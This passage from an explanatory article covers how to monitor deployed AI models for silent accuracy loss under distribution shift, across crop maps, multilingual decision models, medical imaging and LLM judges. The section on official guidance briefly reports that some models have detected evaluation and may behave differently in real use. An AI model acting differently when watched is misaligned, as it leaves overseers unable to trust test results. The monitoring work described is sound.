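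The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, regardless of how good the auxiliary model is. In the main experiments, that level was 25%, which is rather high for an operator who must send out a field team after each alarm. The guarantee assumes that the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current ones, so it would not hold for labels collected along roads.

In one experiment, a monitor tracked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step provided one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, some questions were harder, and the model's average loss crossed the acceptable limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a version that used only the true labels.

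The unlabelled questions therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. A better auxiliary model helped more. With a fixed η, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest auxiliary model and at step 461 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Provisional labels reduce the noise in the estimate but also widen its possible range, which loosens the limits. They speed up detection only when the reduction in noise outweighs the wider range.

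In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the loss crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only version did so at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the test.

Even the faster alarm came after more than 200 new labels, far more than the 24 that can reveal a severe collapse in a single test. It took longer because the limits have to hold at every step and the average since deployment includes the earlier steps, when the model still worked well. This kind of monitoring suits a service that receives labels continuously. A crop-mapping agency that visits fields once a season could draw a new random sample each year and test it separately.

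### Adapting predictions to ten new countries

Labels from the deployment region can also improve the predictions that PPI uses. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, using satellite images and household surveys to estimate average wealth across ten countries that their model had not seen in training. The true average on the survey's index was −0.049, but the model's predictions averaged 0.115.

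Their method works in these steps:

1. It divides the local labels into groups.
2. For each group, it uses the labels in the other groups to learn a simple correction to the model's predictions.
3. It applies PPI with the corrected predictions, using the held-out group to remove the remaining bias.
4. It averages the results over the groups.

A correction looks too accurate on the labels used to fit it, so those labels need to be kept separate from the ones used to check it. Another version of the method gives separate weights to the original predictions and the correction, and can set both weights to zero. With enough labels, it should do no worse than using the labels alone.

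With 200 labels, the mean squared error of PPI was 31% of the error from labels alone, and the corrected version reduced it to 26%. Reaching the same error with labels alone would take about 645 labels for PPI and 770 for the corrected version.

PPI helped much more here than in the crop tests because the wealth predictions still correlated strongly with true wealth in the new countries (0.83). With plenty of unlabelled data, the best weighting of such predictions leaves 1 − 0.83² = 31% of the variance, which matches the result. A crop model with a similarly strong correlation between mapped and true area could help a ministry estimate a national harvest from few field visits, even if the map was biased.

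Predictions that transfer poorly can make an estimate less accurate. When Vadlamani and colleagues used a tumour detector to estimate the share of tumour images at two new hospitals, ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) was sometimes less accurate than the labels alone. For most sample sizes, the corrected version's error was 53% to 58% of the labels-only error. Both tests used labels from a random sample of the new data, so they do not show how well the method works when labels come from wherever is convenient.

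## Monitoring other deployed AI systems

Hospitals and software companies also use models where they have few labels. A hospital may use a scan classifier developed on images from different machines, and a model tested in English may receive requests in Tamil. Researchers in both fields have measured whether the signals that failed for crop maps work any better in these settings.

### Confidence in new languages

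The closest parallel to a crop classifier is a decision model, a language model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. It might choose which tool an assistant should call or decide whether a request is harmful. The application accepts answers above a confidence threshold and escalates the rest.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models on the same questions in 14 languages. For each model, it found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied that threshold to the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models, with changes from English in percentage points.

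| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Although the application accepted fewer answers in Tamil than in English (80% against 85%), the share of accepted answers that were wrong was twice as high (10% against 5%).

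Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, compared with only about a quarter as much when Prithvi received images from the wrong season. The average accuracy losses here are far smaller than Prithvi's, but some models and tasks did much worse than average. Eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil. Their confidence fell by about 10 points, so an operator who compared it with their confidence in English would have had a warning. On safety tasks in Swahili, accuracy across all 25 models fell by 15 points and confidence by only about 3. A filter for harmful requests could therefore become much less accurate in Swahili with almost no visible sign.

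*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports larger losses for four older models on a multilingual multiple-choice exam. Low-resource languages have little text available for training. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | ECE, high-resource | ECE, low-resource | AUROC, high-resource | AUROC, low-resource |
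|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 55% | 35% | 17% | 27% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Phi | 56% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 18% | 17% | 37% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 34% | 15% | 30% | 39% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In low-resource languages, Phi's confidence was practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek and Mistral scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options in these languages, so some of their answers may have failed because of their format.

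Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Questions are harder for a model in a language it handles poorly. Training can add to the problem. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), instruction tuning made models more confident in low-resource languages without making them more accurate. That study recommends label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, but Du and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their training runs.

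Test questions from a convenient source can hide the loss, much as labels from large, accessible fields do in crop mapping. Du and colleagues gave the models the same questions in two versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the loss relative to English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. A company that translates its English test set automatically could miss more than half of the loss.

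### Prediction sets and accuracy estimates in medicine

Conformal prediction failed in new clinics, as the theory predicts. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and used 1,000 images to calibrate prediction sets, which should contain the correct label at a chosen rate. The sets reached that rate on other images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two new ones. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the rate.

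Fewer labels would also work, with less precision. Actual coverage is typically within about 1 point of a 90% target with 1,000 calibration labels, and within about 3 points with 100.

Correct overall coverage can hide a dangerous failure. In a test with seven skin conditions, the prediction sets met the coverage target on average, but they contained the true condition too often for common moles and too seldom for melanoma. The coverage guarantee also has little practical value when there are only two classes. A model could reach 90% coverage by listing both "tumour" and "no tumour" for 90% of images and giving a single wrong answer for the rest.

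Label-free accuracy estimates did better in medicine than for Prithvi. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which extends estimators such as average thresholded confidence (ATC). MOVAL learns a separate threshold for each predicted class instead of one for all predictions, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several such estimates.

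The team trained a skin-lesion classifier on one dataset and applied it to seven datasets from other institutions. The table shows how far each accuracy estimate was from the true accuracy on average.

| Estimate | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 20.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 15.3 |
| ATC with confidence | 8.3 |
| ATC with the energy score | 4.9 |
| MOVAL | 3.9 |

ATC with the right score was almost as good as MOVAL, but an operator without labels would not know which score to choose. MOVAL's averaging reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. However, the team used different combinations of estimates for different tasks, which may make MOVAL's results look better than they would be on a new task.

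MOVAL's estimates were much less reliable for measures that give weight to rare classes. Across the skin images and two sets of ordinary photographs, its average error was 3.1 points for accuracy but 14.8 for the F1 score. A hospital concerned mostly with melanoma would need the less reliable F1 estimate.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or imaging procedure. They assume the patients are similar and doctors label diseases in the same way. A crop model moved to another continent would break the equivalent assumptions, because both the crops and their growing seasons differ. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample. They also suggest manual review when the confidence scores give very different estimates.

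### Finding the cause of a shift

A monitor that compares only a model's outputs can miss a change in the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 250 mammography exams, a detector based on outputs found 25% of scanner changes, while detectors based on embeddings from trained encoders found at least 80%. Comparing outputs worked better for changes in disease frequency. With 1,000 test images, a combination of the two methods detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. The false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% on most datasets.

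The team then tried to identify the cause of each shift:

1. They estimated the new disease frequency from the model's outputs.
2. They resampled the reference images to match that frequency.
3. They compared the new images with the resampled ones. If the embeddings no longer differed, they attributed the shift to disease frequency alone.
4. If the embeddings still differed, the images themselves had changed. They then compared the outputs to see whether disease frequency had changed as well.

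With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure frequency changes and 85% of mixed shifts. A crop-mapping agency could use the same steps to check whether a new region looks unfamiliar because its crop mix is different. The method could still mistake a concept shift for a change in crop mix. With the two barleys, for example, it would conclude that farmers in the new region grow more winter barley.

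Roschewitz and colleagues measured how often the detectors found a shift, not how much accuracy the shift cost.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show why the cause of a data shift matters when estimating how much performance a model loses. Their model predicts which customers of a music service will stop subscribing. In one scenario, they increased the share of inactive customers, and in another, they imitated a database fault that wrongly recorded half of the customers as inactive. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but only the real change means that more customers are likely to leave.

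The team estimated the model's F1 score in three ways. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, while optimal transport, which matches new records to old labelled ones, assumes that only the recording has changed. The simplest method assumes that the score is the same as before. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
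|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or both causes were present, the method did worse than assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline to find out which fault occurred, reproduce it on old data with known labels, and then adjust for changes in the customers. In tests with simulated faults, separating the effect of the fault from the effect of customer changes generally improved the estimates. An operator could do the same with the Sentinel-2 offset by adding it to labelled images from the training region, running the crop model, and measuring the drop in performance directly.

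Monitoring metadata can detect changes only in the variables that someone records. As Roschewitz and colleagues point out, a hospital that tracks only patients' age and sex will miss changes in other characteristics and in how common a disease is. For crop maps, image dates show whether the images missed the growing season, but not whether farmers have switched crops.

### Open-ended assistants

The comparison with crop maps works best for decision models because they also choose from a fixed list. An assistant that writes free text does not, and it can word a correct answer in more than one way, so the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that the answer is correct.

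The tone of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 49% for one with 8 billion. For both Llama models, strongly worded answers were about as accurate as hesitant ones.

Agreement between a model's answers is more promising. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used it to estimate confidence on mathematics problems in languages that differed from the calibration data. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for confidence based on the model's word probabilities. But answers to mathematics problems are easy to compare. Li and colleagues, who developed the FRAP estimator, also warn that agreement can rise under a shift even when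 predictions are consistently wrong.

Companies often have a second language model, called a judge, mark the answers. The share that it approves is not the true accuracy, because the judge also makes mistakes. A small set of answers marked by people can correct for them:

accuracy = (share approved − share of wrong answers approved) / (share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved)

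Suppose the judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it approves 55% of all answers in deployment, the estimated accuracy is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%.

Measuring how often approved and rejected answers are right in the marked set, then applying those rates in deployment, gives a biased estimate when the model's accuracy differs between the two. If 75% of the answers in the marked set were right, the rates would be 93% and 27%, and the estimate would be 63% instead of the true 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports simulations in which several estimators became biased when true accuracy differed between the marked set and deployment, while one based on the judge's error rates did not. The error-rate correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both settings, so a judge that understands Tamil poorly would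 need a marked set in Tamil.

Label-free estimators have had little testing on other deployed AI systems. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Evaluate* that evaluating new models on unlabelled data is unexplored even for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query.

Assistants also lack the records used to check crop maps. A farm register may later show what grew in each field, but often nobody records whether an assistant's advice was right. Because each pixel has known coordinates, an operator can draw a random sample of places before making the map. There is no list of future conversations to sample from, and the mix of conversations can change overnight when a customer adds the assistant to a new product.

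### What official guidance asks for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which check whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society. Silent collapse belongs mainly to the first kind.

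Their report describes problems and sets no requirements. Practitioners told them that monitoring methods lack trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Privacy is another obstacle, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. A crop model cannot do this, so its test scores are at least not misleading for that reason.

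The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* provides for post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to find out whether anything needs correcting. Providers of high-risk systems must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original text required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. A copy of the amended Act's *Article 72*, published before the amendment took effect, instead calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The article leaves others to choose the monitoring method and decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

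### A monitoring procedure

An operator can combine the checks in the order below, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Before deployment, the operator should decide how large a drop in performance is unacceptable for each important group, such as a crop or a language, and keep a labelled reference set. Evidence supports the individual checks, but the studies discussed here did not test the full sequence.

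| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check metadata and data processing | Wrong dates, new sensors, missing values, new languages or software versions | Causes that nobody records |
| 2. Compare inputs with the reference data | Unfamiliar images or requests | Changes in the correct answers, and whether a shift does harm |
| 3. Compare outputs and confidence with a local baseline | Sudden changes in the mix of answers, large falls in confidence | Confident mistakes, and failures already present in the baseline |
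| 4. Reproduce suspected causes on labelled data, or use a label-free estimator | The approximate loss from a known cause | Unknown causes, and losses that violate the estimator's assumptions |
| 5. Label a random sample from the deployment setting | Large average losses from any cause | Small losses, and failures in groups with few labels |
| 6. Repeat after every season, update or change of users | New failures | Failures between checks |

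The suitability filter and tests based on disagreement between models also belong in step 4. An alarm in the early steps can show where to label first, but step 5 is still necessary if there is no alarm. Any extra labels for suspicious cases need to be weighted because those cases are oversampled.

Suppose an agency wants to use Prithvi, the model trained on United States crops, near Giurgiu in Romania. Checking the image dates against the local crop calendar would prevent the collapse that Kolluru and colleagues found with out-of-season images. The agency would also check for the Sentinel-2 offset, cloud cover and missing bands, and use labelled United States images to test any fault it found.

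These checks would not show that the model is suitable. Even with well-timed images, it mislabelled most of the land at Giurgiu, yet its mean confidence was higher there than at Dimmitt in Texas. A threshold on mean confidence that accepted Dimmitt would therefore also accept Giurgiu. Comparing the model's output with official crop areas might reveal the problem if it overestimated some crops, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

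A random sample of about 44 independent labels would give an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% false-alarm rate, if accuracy fell from 0.65, the model's average in the United States, to 0.43, its accuracy at Giurgiu. The next year's farm register could then provide a much larger test, if Romania's paying agency shared it.

Suppose a company uses a language model to route customer requests, with a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English. Logging the language of each request would show when Tamil-speaking customers arrive. Comparing embeddings would probably flag Tamil too, but it might also flag German, in which the models lost only 1.7 points on average.

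Mean confidence would help if the company's model resembled those built on Qwen3.8, but it would help less if the main problem were safety tasks in Swahili. An English baseline would be better than none, but even in English the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −6.4 to +5.7 points across models, so the company should measure that gap for its own model. The company could also have its English test set translated into Tamil, preferably by human translators.

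Next, the company would have people check a random sample of real Tamil requests, with suitable privacy protection. They would need to label about 205 accepted answers to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. The model accepts about 80% of Tamil requests, so the company would need to sample about 256.

The same labels can help correct the threshold. When Du and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, accuracy on other questions averaged 93.7% with 50 labels, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, so people or other models would have to handle the remaining 40%.

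The company would need to repeat the sample more often than the crop agency, because its users and software can change at any time. If it can label a few random requests every day, prediction-powered risk monitoring would let it watch for harmful changes without accumulating false alarms. For an assistant that writes free text, people would first have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. The company could start with narrow tasks where people can agree, such as whether the assistant quoted the right refund deadline.
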